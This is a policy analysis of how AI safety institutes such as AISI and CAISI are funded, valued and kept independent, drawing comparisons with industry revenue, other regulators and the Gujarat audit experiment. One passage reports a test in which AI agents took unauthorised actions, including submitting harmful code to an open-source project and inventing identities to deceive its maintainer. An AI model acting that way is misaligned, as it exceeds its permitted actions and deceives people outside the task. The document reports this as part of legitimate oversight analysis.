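An institute's budget will rarely look small next to the replacement cost of its tests, because a private tester has to pay for similar staff and computers. CEPA says AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. Thirty tests at £900,000 each would be worth £27m, less than half of the £60m that AISI is due to receive in a single year. AISI took about three years to evaluate that many models. Its budget also pays for research and advice to ministers, so the comparison is unfair in one respect, but those activities would need a justification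 other than replacement cost.

Avoided loss is the damage that the developer escapes because the testers found a fault in time. For one fault, a simple version of the calculation is:

private value = (1 − q) × (d × L − C)

Suppose an attack using the fault would cost the developer £200m in lost customers, legal claims and emergency repairs (L). Repairing the fault costs £500,000 (C) and reduces the probability of that attack by 2.5 percentage points (d). The repair then prevents an expected loss of £5m, a gain of £4.5m after its cost. If there is a 60% chance that the developer would have found and repaired the fault in time without the institute (q), the institute can claim the remaining 40% of that gain, or £1.8m. If the developer's own testers are better and q is 90%, the institute's contribution falls to £450,000.

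This calculation weakens the claim that one serious fault could pay for an institute. With q at 60% and the other numbers unchanged, L would have to be about £6bn for a single finding to be worth £60m. About 33 faults worth £1.8m each would also cover AISI's planned annual budget. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports in a few months of 2025, so 33 faults a year across several developers is possible, but their total value would depend on how many could have led to a loss of £200m.

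A developer's willingness to pay for a test is the most it would give up to have it. No published price shows this amount, but companies already contribute in kind. OpenAI built special test configurations for AISI and met its team about once a week, while Anthropic kept in daily contact with the testers during critical phases. If five engineers spent half their time on such work for three months, at £40,000 per person per month, cooperation would cost the developer £300,000. The developer would presumably expect at least that much in return, which could include goodwill with the government as well as better safeguards.

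OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a much larger contribution of model credits and access, worth up to £200m according to techUK, for British biosecurity work. This is weak evidence of what testing is worth to them, because the biosecurity work is separate from AISI's and the credits may cost the companies far less than their face value. For example, if running the models cost 30% of the listed price, the full £200m would cost them £60m. The contribution may also bring them future customers.

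| Method | Result in the example | Data that would replace the invented numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | £900,000 per test | Private testers' quotes for the same work; staff hours and computing per test at AISI or CAISI |
| Avoided loss | £1.8m per fault | Developers' records of when their own staff found similar faults; costs of past incidents; insurance claims |
| Willingness to pay | at least £300,000 per test | Staff time that developers spend on cooperation; fees they accept or refuse |

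The three results are different estimates of the same benefit, so they should not be added together. If a private firm could find the £1.8m fault for £900,000, a developer that lost access to the institute would hire the firm and be £900,000 worse off. The developer would lose the full £1.8m only if no private tester could find the fault. The argument from value to developers is therefore strongest for tests that need government knowledge, and much weaker for tests that a competent contractor could repeat.

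### Private and public value in four cases

When a developer repairs a weakness, the developer and the public both gain, but often by different amounts. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent put users' accounts at risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack would have cost users £90m and OpenAI £10m. OpenAI would have a financial reason to consider only the £10m when deciding how much testing to buy. An estimate of the value to OpenAI alone would leave out £90m of the £100m benefit. The gap between the two losses would be smaller if users claimed compensation or stopped being customers.

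A test finding that delays a release can cost the developer money and still benefit society. Suppose a new model would earn £10m a week and a finding delays it by four weeks, costing the developer £40m. If releasing the faulty model carried a 20% chance of causing £500m of harm to other people, the delay prevents an expected £100m of harm, and society gains £60m after subtracting the developer's loss. An institute that had to prove its value to developers would have to count this test as a £40m loss.

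AISI cannot order a developer to delay a release, so its findings lead to a delay only if the developer agrees or another part of government steps in. The American government stepped in twice in 2026, when it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. But CAISI played little part in either decision, even though Transformer reports that it seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline.

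Publishing an unfavourable result can also serve the public's interest but not the developer's. AISI ran 122 runs of the cyber test in which agents acted against real people and organisations. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in ten of them, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in all but two. In one case, an agent submitted harmful code to an outside open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe ordinary use.

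Other testers could use AISI's report to make their experiments safer, but for Anthropic it was bad publicity. The company acknowledged failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour, paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its monitoring. Weeks after the report, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong, who cites the Financial Times.

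Nobody has shown that the report caused the refusal. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, which might be the reason, although AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 under a similar restriction. Whatever the reason, Anthropic turned down a free test, so for that release it either expected the test's drawbacks to outweigh its benefits or had another constraint that mattered more than the benefits. Estimates based on companies that agree to testing will miss cases like this and so overstate how much developers in general value testing.

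When a free tool's value is spread across many users, none of them has much reason to pay for it. AISI publishes Inspect, a software framework for writing and running tests of AI models. Anyone can use it, so it gives no developer an advantage over its rivals. Suppose 50 organisations each save £40,000 a year by using Inspect, and AISI spends £1m a year maintaining it. The total saving is £2m a year, but no single user would pay more than £40,000 a year.

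Developers sometimes give away their own safety work. Anthropic, for example, promised to share the approach behind its nuclear filter through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint body, so that other companies could build similar protections with the NNSA. One possible motive is that an accident with any company's model could damage confidence in all of them. That would give developers a shared interest in better testing, but each would still prefer the others to pay for it.

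### What industry lobbying shows

Developers have also asked governments to fund the institutes. In October 2024 the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, organised a letter to the leaders of Congress. More than 60 organisations signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. ITI and ARI (2024) called for a law that would establish the American institute and give it the resources for research and pre-deployment testing. They cited innovation, national security and the risk that other countries would write the rules for AI. They did not mention faults found in members' products or money saved on testing.

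In Britain, techUK asked for more AISI funding in its Budget submission in 2026 and welcomed the extra £120m as a "win". It praised the institute for its technical expertise and the international credibility it gives the country. But the members' main request in techUK's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) was for a pledge of no additional business taxes for the rest of the parliament. techUK suggested that the government support this pledge by restraining day-to-day spending, including on welfare.

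Companies may simply like free services, and techUK's two requests fit that explanation well. A company that pays nothing will ask for more testing even if it values the tests at far less than they cost. Lobbying can therefore show that companies expect some benefit, but not that the benefit exceeds the budget.

When a developer lobbies for an institute's budget, that is some evidence that it expects to benefit from testing. Testing takes up a developer's staff time even when the institute charges no fee. The developer also has to show outsiders its unprotected models and known weaknesses, and risk an embarrassing result. A company that expected nothing in return would have good reason to keep quiet about the budget, or to ask that the institute spend the money on something else.

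However, the benefits companies expect from government testing may have little to do with better safeguards. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* asks for a stronger CAISI and for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems. This is part of OpenAI's case for a single national safety regime, at a time when several states have passed their own laws. A company could support a federal tester mainly to avoid dealing with many different sets of rules. CEPA warns that competing national standards could likewise make a developer go through several overlapping evaluations. An institute whose results other governments accepted would save developers that repetition, a private benefit even if the institute never finds a fault.

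Many supporters of public funding do not develop frontier models. The National Retail Federation and the defence company Lockheed Martin signed the letter to Congress. In ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026), a regional vice-president of the software company Veeam called the money for AISI "hugely encouraging". Such companies may want safer products from their suppliers, and they benefit from testing without giving an institute access to anything. Their support is evidence of value to AI customers, which an estimate of value to developers would leave out.

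A government would have to see what developers do when they are charged for testing to learn how much they value it. Even if they value it highly, that would not settle who should pay. A company that saves far more from testing than it costs can afford to buy it, and taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should pay for it instead.

### The Australian case for a testing industry

An institute could also bring economic benefits to the country that hosts it. In Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, the Australian MP Kate Chaney argues that testing, validation and compliance work tends to gather in countries with strong institutions and credible oversight, and that Australia could attract more of it. Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and gave it A$30m over four years, an average of A$7.5m a year. Chaney wants to raise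 this to as much as A$100m a year. She points to Britain, whose institute has about 16 times the funding of Australia's and has the respect of the frontier developers she has spoken to.

She also expects a better-informed government to regulate more carefully. Without its own experts, Australia might be too cautious and lose some of AI's economic benefits, which could reach A$115bn a year by 2030, by one estimate she cites. The proposed increase of A$92.5m a year is about 0.08% of that, so the institute would pay for itself if it raised the benefits by that percentage. As with the break-even calculation for catastrophes, though, nobody could measure a change that small.

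The claim about a testing industry is easier to check, because officials can count companies and jobs. Suppose each new testing job produces A$200,000 a year. If the workers would otherwise have been idle, about 460 jobs would match the proposed increase. But people who can test AI models have other options, and if they would have produced A$150,000 a year in other Australian jobs, each testing job adds only A$50,000 and the country would need 1,850 of them. Specialists who moved from abroad would add more, because Australia would not lose their output from another job.

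The evidence that institutes attract testers is thin. London has both AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour. But METR, another tester, is in Berkeley, close to the leading American developers, even though the American institute has a much smaller budget than AISI. Testers may gather where developers and skilled staff already are. AISI recruited from Google DeepMind's London laboratory, so some of the talent was in Britain before the institute. CEPA also reports that British technology start-ups raised over $14.5bn in the first part of 2026, but that total covers the whole sector and does not show how much went to testing companies or whether AISI influenced it.

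A large institute could slow the growth of the private AI testing industry. A start-up that sells safety tests has to compete with a government body that offers similar tests free and can draw on classified knowledge. The institute would help such companies more if it published methods they could use, trained staff who later joined them, or bought some of its tests from them. Britain has a plan to develop private AI testing and assurance, but according to techUK, the October 2026 Budget included no dedicated funding for it.

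## Comparing institute budgets with industry revenue

Dividing an institute's budget by the industry's revenue takes only two numbers, while estimating what a test is worth takes data that developers rarely publish, such as the cost of past incidents. Campaigners and journalists often make budget comparisons of this kind. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), by the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued that US spending on AI safety did not match US investment in AI. The technology journalist Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, called AISI's £27m fund for research on controlling AI "a rounding error" next to the trillions going into development. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* ended its list of the October 2026 Budget measures with Anthropic's operating expenses for the previous year,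 which were more than $12bn.

### The ratio to revenue

The calculation divides one year's budget by the developers' combined run rate, which is their current revenue scaled to a full year. Anthropic's run rate was $81bn on 31 October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic’s potential record IPO draws orders for six times the shares available*. OpenAI's was about $50bn at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Together they total about $131bn.

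AISI's planned budget for 2026/27 is £60m (about $80m), or 0.06% of the two companies' combined revenue at the current run rate. CAISI's $10m appropriation is 0.008%. If AISI receives its extra £120m evenly over three years, its budget will rise to 0.10% of that revenue.

Anthropic's run rate is more reliable than OpenAI's. It comes from the filing for the company's stock-market listing, and combines usage fees from the latest 28 days with one month of subscriptions, both scaled up to a year. EconoTimes gives no source for OpenAI's run rate, which is also a month more recent. In *Scoop*, an Axios report from late September, Mills (2026) cited unnamed people who put OpenAI's recurring revenue at nearly $70bn. But OpenAI told investors that month that the figure was about $50bn, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. With the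 higher figure, AISI's share would be 0.05%.

The result is similar for revenue the companies have already earned. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10bn, according to one unnamed person in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* gives $16.96bn for Anthropic. A quarter of AISI's annual budget is 0.07% of the two companies' combined revenue.

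The companies' combined revenue is still imprecise, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. The total also leaves out Google, Microsoft and xAI, which have testing agreements with CAISI. Including their AI revenue would make the ratios even smaller.

### Other denominators

The budgets look even smaller next to the industry's capital spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720bn to $740bn. AISI's budget is about 0.011% of the midpoint. Much of the money has already been spent. *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that these four companies and Oracle spent $556.9bn between January and September.

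However, this capital spending buys buildings and equipment that will last for years, and not all of it is for AI. It also overlaps with the developers' own costs. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110bn on Amazon's cloud and about $114.5bn on Google's over seven to ten years, so adding those payments to capital spending would count some of the same data centres twice.

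Mixing time periods can distort the ratio even more. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9bn, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. AISI's yearly budget is 0.009% of that total, but this comparison is misleading because many of the payments stretch to 2045. Anthropic owes $70.7bn in the year to September 2027, and AISI's budget is 0.11% of that, almost 13 times the first percentage.

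It would be more informative to compare institute budgets with what developers spend on their own safety work, but there is no reliable public figure for it. Safety spending is also hard to separate from product spending, since training a model to refuse dangerous requests is part of making the product. If safety took 1% of Anthropic's $12bn in operating expenses, or $120m, AISI's budget would equal two thirds of that amount. At 5%, it would equal about 13%. OpenAI has given £5.6m to AISI's research fund, but a single grant is little indication of the company's total safety spending.

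| Denominator | Amount | AISI (£60m, about $80m) | CAISI ($10m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, combined run rate | $131bn | 0.06% | 0.008% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, third-quarter revenue times four | $108bn | 0.07% | 0.009% |
| Anthropic's commitments due in the year to September 2027 | $70.7bn | 0.11% | 0.014% |
| Capital spending by four companies in 2026, midpoint | $730bn | 0.011% | 0.0014% |
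| Total spending by the institute's own government, rounded | £1.3tn (UK), $7tn (US federal) | 0.005% | 0.0001% |

### The $850m estimate

The last row of the table allows a comparison between countries. IFP calculates that if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on its testing center as Britain does, it would spend $850m a year, which is 85 times CAISI's appropriation.

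IFP's text does not give the totals behind its $850m figure, which is hard to reproduce. AISI's £66m for 2025/26 was about 0.005% of UK public spending of roughly £1.3tn. The same share of US federal spending, roughly $7tn, is about $355m. Including state and local governments raises US spending to around $11tn and the result to about $560m. Getting $850m from the federal total would require UK spending of only about £540bn. IFP may have excluded large items such as pensions and debt interest from the UK total, but there is no note of this in its text.

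Even $355m would be a weak target for CAISI. It is the right amount only if Britain chose its own budget correctly and a country with a larger budget needs proportionally more testing, but testing a model takes about the same work in America as in Britain. IFP itself estimated that CAISI's duties would cost $84m, less than a quarter of $355m and a tenth of the published estimate.

### Does the need for testing grow with revenue?

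A low ratio of institute budget to industry revenue shows that the budget is too small only if the need for testing grows in proportion to revenue. The argument also assumes that the budget was about right in some starting year. Anthropic's accounts provide real numbers for applying both assumptions.

Daily Sabah gives Anthropic's revenue as $41m in 2023, $386m in 2024 and $4.59bn in 2025. AISI's budget for 2025/26 was about 1.9% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. To keep that share at Anthropic's October 2026 run rate, AISI would need almost $1.6bn a year. In 2023, the same share would have given the task force that preceded AISI less than $0.8m, enough for about two technical employees at the cost IFP assumes for CAISI. The British government started the task force with £100m because it was preparing for models that did not exist yet, and a budget tied to revenue would have arrived after the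 testers needed it.

Several things that do affect the cost of testing may grow along with the industry:

- **The number of models.** More developers and more frequent releases mean more tests. But Anthropic's two releases of 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are variants of one underlying model, so testers may be able to share much of the work between them.
- **The difficulty of the tests.** IFP explains that testers have to try different tools and set-ups around a model to find out the most it can do. They then read through hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it really solved a task. For hidden backdoors and resistance to attack, IFP thinks an institute could hire many more people before the extra staff stopped being useful.
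- **The price of computing.** Anthropic spent nearly $9bn on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier. An institute needs far less. If the full $84m in IFP's plan follows its stated ratios, computing is about $5.7m of it, and quadrupling that cost would add about $17m.
- **The price of staff.** Salaries make up most of an institute's costs, and AI companies compete for the same people.

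Suppose, using invented figures, that over one year the number of models rises by half, each test takes twice as many hours and each hour costs 20% more. An institute whose budget was sufficient at the start of the year would need 3.6 times as much at the end (1.5 × 2 × 1.2). Observer reports that Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier. A budget that grew at that rate would be more than three times what the institute needed, while a flat budget would cover little more than a quarter of the need. CAISI's appropriation has been flat for three years, which is a better reason for concern than its size relative to industry revenue.

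Revenue can also change without any change in risk. OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August the company said the ads were on course to bring in $1bn a year. They add to the denominator without making the models more dangerous. Price cuts can have the opposite effect, since more people may use a model while revenue per user falls. Anthropic sells Mythos only to vetted organisations because of its abilities in fields such as hacking, and this caution limits its sales. Anyone can download Kimi K3, the Chinese model that completed a simulated network attack, and run it without paying its developer.

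A developer's revenue gives some indication of how much harm a faulty model could do. Anthropic had 11,900 customers each bringing in at least $100,000 a year in September 2026, up from more than 1,500 at the end of 2025, so a serious fault in one of its models could now hurt many more businesses. Finding such a fault is therefore more valuable, but testing a model costs about the same however many customers it has.

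### Overseers in other industries

Older industries might provide the missing benchmark for how much oversight should cost. The table uses rounded figures for about 2024, which are accurate enough for an order-of-magnitude comparison. The revenue figure for nuclear power is about 780 terawatt-hours of American nuclear electricity multiplied by an assumed wholesale price of $40 per megawatt-hour.

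| Overseer | Yearly cost | Size of the industry | Cost as a share | Same share of $131bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (US), safety office | $1.7bn | $250bn in airline revenue | 0.7% | $0.9bn |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (US) | $0.95bn | $31bn in electricity | 3% | $4bn |
| Financial Conduct Authority (UK) | £0.75bn | £200bn in economic output | 0.4% | $0.5bn |

The financial figure is less comparable than the others. It is a share of output, which is smaller than revenue, so it looks too high. But it also leaves out the cost of the Bank of England's supervision of banks and insurers, which makes it look too low. Even so, 0.4% is about six times AISI's share of developer revenue and about 50 times CAISI's.

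Part of this gap arises because the comparison uses worldwide revenue for a national institute, while the aviation figure compares the American regulator's costs with the revenue of American airlines. If British customers provided an assumed 4% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, AISI would cost about 1.5% of those British sales, twice the aviation figure. CAISI's budget would still be small relative to American sales, because the United States is likely to be a much larger market for both companies.

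Approval bodies also do different work from AI safety institutes. They have to decide on every application, inspect what they have approved and defend their decisions in court. The aviation regulator certifies aircraft designs, licenses pilots and inspects airlines. The nuclear regulator keeps inspectors permanently at reactor sites. AISI and CAISI can choose which models to test and how thoroughly, and neither has to decide whether a product may go on sale. The New York Times points out that most governments have no system for reviewing AI like the ones they have for drugs and cars. A law that required approval for each frontier model would create work that the current budgets don't cover.

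Dividing budgets by the number of firms overseen, instead of by industry revenue, can reverse the ranking. The Financial Conduct Authority oversees roughly 40,000 firms, so it spends an average of about £19,000 on each. If AISI concentrated on six developers, it would have £10m for each. These figures don't show that either body has too much or too little money, because a frontier developer is far harder to examine than a small insurance broker.

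### Inadequate, affordable or worth the cost

People cite the small ratio of institute budgets to industry revenue to argue that the budgets are inadequate, that the industry could afford to pay for testing, and that testing is worth its cost. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

The ratio of an institute's budget to industry revenue is poor evidence that the institute is underfunded, because the ratio would remain tiny even if the institute had all the money it needed. The fully equipped CAISI that IFP describes would cost $84m, or 0.06% of the combined run rate, which is the same share as AISI now. Work left undone is better evidence. IFP reports that policymakers get few briefings because the government lacks experts, and that no one has the resources to answer questions such as whether AI systems already running on classified networks have exploitable flaws. The Center for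 AI Policy's case in 2024 was likewise stronger where it described the American institute's tasks. The institute, which worked in a leaky building, had to develop a young science of testing and had just agreed to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The ratio doesn't measure the benefits of testing, so a supporter would have to estimate them to show that testing is worth its cost. Protecting 0.06% of the developers' revenue, an amount equal to AISI's budget, would gain developers less than that budget, because a company that loses a sale also avoids the cost of serving that customer. If developers kept 15 cents of each dollar of protected sales, AISI would have to protect about $535m of revenue a year, or 0.4% of the run rate, to match its budget. Benefits to the public would lower that threshold, but they would also have to be estimated separately.

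The ratio best supports the claim that the industry could afford to pay. AISI's planned budget and IFP's equipped CAISI would together cost about $164m a year, or 0.13% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate. Revenue alone does not prove they have money to spare, since both are losing money. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports third-quarter operating losses of $10.9bn at OpenAI and $567m at Anthropic. Paying for both institutes would have added about $41m to those losses, increasing them by less than 0.4%. Anthropic's net loss over nine months was much larger, at $104bn, but about $94.3bn of it was a non-cash accounting charge.

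Anthropic also has large reserves, which the blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put at $131bn before the share sale in November. At an assumed interest rate of 4%, that money would earn about $5.2bn a year, 65 times AISI's planned budget. But Anthropic has already committed much of it to computing. A small developer without such reserves might find the same bill much harder to pay.

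Taxpayers can afford the testing too. AISI takes about 0.005% of UK public spending, and according to IFP, even its $84m version of CAISI would cost less than the US Department of War spends in an hour. Since both the industry and the state could easily pay, affordability is no reason to prefer one funder over the other.

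## Whether a tester can depend on those it tests

Governments and the AI industry could both afford testing, so the choice between them depends partly on how each source of money would affect the tester's judgement. A tester is independent if nobody with a stake in the result can decide what it tests, finds or reports. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence. By that standard, an institute that takes no money from developers may still not be independent.

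### Four parts of independence

A tester's independence depends on who pays it, who chooses it, who grants it access to the model, and who controls publication of the results.

| Part | How it can distort a test | Position at AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The payer can cut the money after an unwelcome result | Taxpayers |
| Who chooses the tester | A company can pick a lenient tester | Each country has one institute, but a developer can decline its tests or use a private tester |
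| Who grants access | A company can refuse, delay or restrict a test | The developer, voluntarily |
| Who controls publication | Whoever holds the results can keep them secret or soften them | The institute and its government, while developers decide what goes in their own system cards |

In ordinary commercial auditing, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is similar. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee, due to meet by 31 January 2027, will assess whether they have kept to the accord.

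Money can also influence individual testers. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that people who move from AI companies into testing may still own shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope for a job at a company they are testing. AISI has recruited from OpenAI and Google, so these risks exist even when taxpayers pay the salaries. Brundage and colleagues recommend that testers disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between industry and auditing, in either direction.

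AISI has also received money from a developer. OpenAI contributed to its research fund, but that money supports research on controlling AI, not tests of OpenAI's models.

### Dependence on access

If Anthropic stopped cooperating with AISI, the institute would keep its whole budget but lose early access to a leading developer's models. In a similar case, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release and has not said publicly why.

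Developers can also limit a test without refusing it. Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. A developer could offer a model only a few days before launch, leaving little time to fix problems. It could also withhold the version without safeguards, so testers would learn how well the safeguards work but less about what the model could do if someone got past them.

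Even testers with generous access rely on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, with auditors taking less on trust at each higher level. They think current AI audits reach the lowest level at best. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels don't exist yet.

Testers depend less on a developer after it releases a model. They can then use the public version, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent, although the developer can still suspend their accounts. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer keep testers out. An institute therefore needs a developer's cooperation most for unreleased closed models, where a warning could also prevent the most harm.

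This dependence could lead even an institute that cared only about the public to withhold findings. In an invented example, publishing an embarrassing finding is worth £5m to the public, and future tests of the same developer's models are worth £30m. If publication raises the chance of losing access by 20 percentage points, the expected loss is £6m, so the institute keeps the finding private. If the law guaranteed access, publication would not risk this loss and the institute would publish.

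AISI published its report on AI agents that acted against real people and organisations, even though Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in most of the cases. Depending on a developer for access therefore doesn't always stop an institute from publishing findings about that developer's models. But outsiders can't count the findings AISI has withheld, so they can't tell from its published reports how often it withholds findings to protect its access.

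### The risk of capture

Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. It doesn't require bribery, and the people involved may believe they are doing a good job.

The main objection to justifying an institute by its value to developers is that this would encourage capture. The institute would have to demonstrate that value at each budget review, and much of the evidence would have to come from the developers, since only they know what a finding saved them. Their satisfaction would become the institute's measure of success, and managers would have a reason to move staff to work that developers praise.

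Developers tend to welcome a private report of a weakness that they can fix before launch. They are less likely to welcome evidence that a model behaves dangerously in a way nobody knows how to correct, or a public comparison that ranks them last. An institute could neglect this less welcome work, which would bias its choice of tests even if every test it ran was accurate.

Supporters can reply that developers want testers to find faults. OpenAI and Anthropic both acted on the institutes' findings, and a tester that found nothing would be of little use to them.

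This reply holds when a company wants information, but not when it already has the information, or doesn't want it, and needs a favourable report to show someone else. A factory that knows it is polluting, for example, gains nothing from an honest measurement but a great deal from a certificate that it meets the legal limit.

Even a company that wants to know about a fault may not want anyone else to know, or may be unwilling to act when most of the harm would fall on other people.

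AI testing has so far mostly provided information, because AISI and CAISI don't issue certificates, but that may be changing. In 2026 the American government delayed one leading model and restricted two others, so developers now have more reason to fear a bad assessment. If test results start to determine whether a model can be sold, developers will want favourable reports as well as useful ones, and that will weaken the case for letting a tester depend on them.

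### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on testers who depend on their clients comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study normally hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reported to both the plant and the regulator.

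Under the system's existing formal safeguards, an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants under this system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

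The sample contained 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer choose.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
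3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with what came out of the chimneys and drains in both groups.

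| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Amount by which auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit, all pollutants | 29 points | about 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants.

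Audit firms reported more honestly when the plant had neither chosen nor paid them, and this was not just because more honest firms had joined the new system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems, and the results held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under one system with its reports under the other.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at 408 plants in the two groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread.) Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

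### What the experiment can and cannot show

The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because every plant under the new system got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. Accuracy pay was added for all of them in the second year. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that it helped, but that evidence is not experimental.

They also argue that each change depended on the others. A flat fee would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, but back-checks made a false report riskier. Back-checks alone would do little if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would continue to win business. A randomly assigned auditor paid too little to do the work might still invent the readings.

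The central pool held money the researchers had raised for the study. The experiment therefore tested what happens when plants stop paying their auditors, but not whether a pool funded by the plants would work as well.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a companion report, describes a second part of the study, in which retired staff of the regulator carried out extra inspections. These roughly doubled the number of inspections, from two to four per plant each year. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty. More tests by an AI safety institute might likewise change little if nobody acts on the results.

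Several conditions in Gujarat are missing from AI testing:

- **Legal access.** A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, about 30% of the plants under the new system failed to submit an audit each year. An AI developer can refuse a government test without breaking any law.
- **An agreed measure.** Two laboratories can measure the same chimney and expect similar results. AI testers still disagree about which tests matter and how to run them.
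- **Large numbers.** Duflo and colleagues could compare hundreds of plants. AISI has evaluated about ten frontier models a year, so back-checking 20% of them would mean repeating two tests. That might catch a serious error but could not show a pattern of bias.
- **A regulator with penalties.** Honest audits could lead to punishment, which gave plants a reason to clean up. AISI and CAISI have no such power.

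Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. The lesson that transfers best concerns who chooses the tester and whether anyone checks the tester's work. If governments ever use private testers' reports to decide which AI models can go on sale, letting each developer pick its own tester would recreate much of the old Gujarat system, whoever paid.

### Enron and credit ratings

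Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. The collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions.

Enron is much weaker evidence about payment than Gujarat. It is a single case, remembered because it ended so badly, and many other companies paid their auditors the same way without hiding a fraud. The consulting work is also a separate problem from the audit fee. An auditor that sells advice has more to lose by offending the client and may end up checking the results of its own work.

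AI safety institutes face a mild version of the second problem. AISI and CAISI have advised Anthropic on its safeguards and may later test safeguards that they helped to improve. They charge nothing for this, so they have no fees to protect, but they could still be slow to see faults in their own suggestions. The risk would be lower if different staff gave the advice and ran the next test.

After Enron, Congress let companies keep paying their auditors but regulated the auditors more closely. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a non-profit body to oversee the auditors of public companies, and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the American financial regulator also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require this. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar overseer for AI auditors, with the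 power to withdraw their accreditation.

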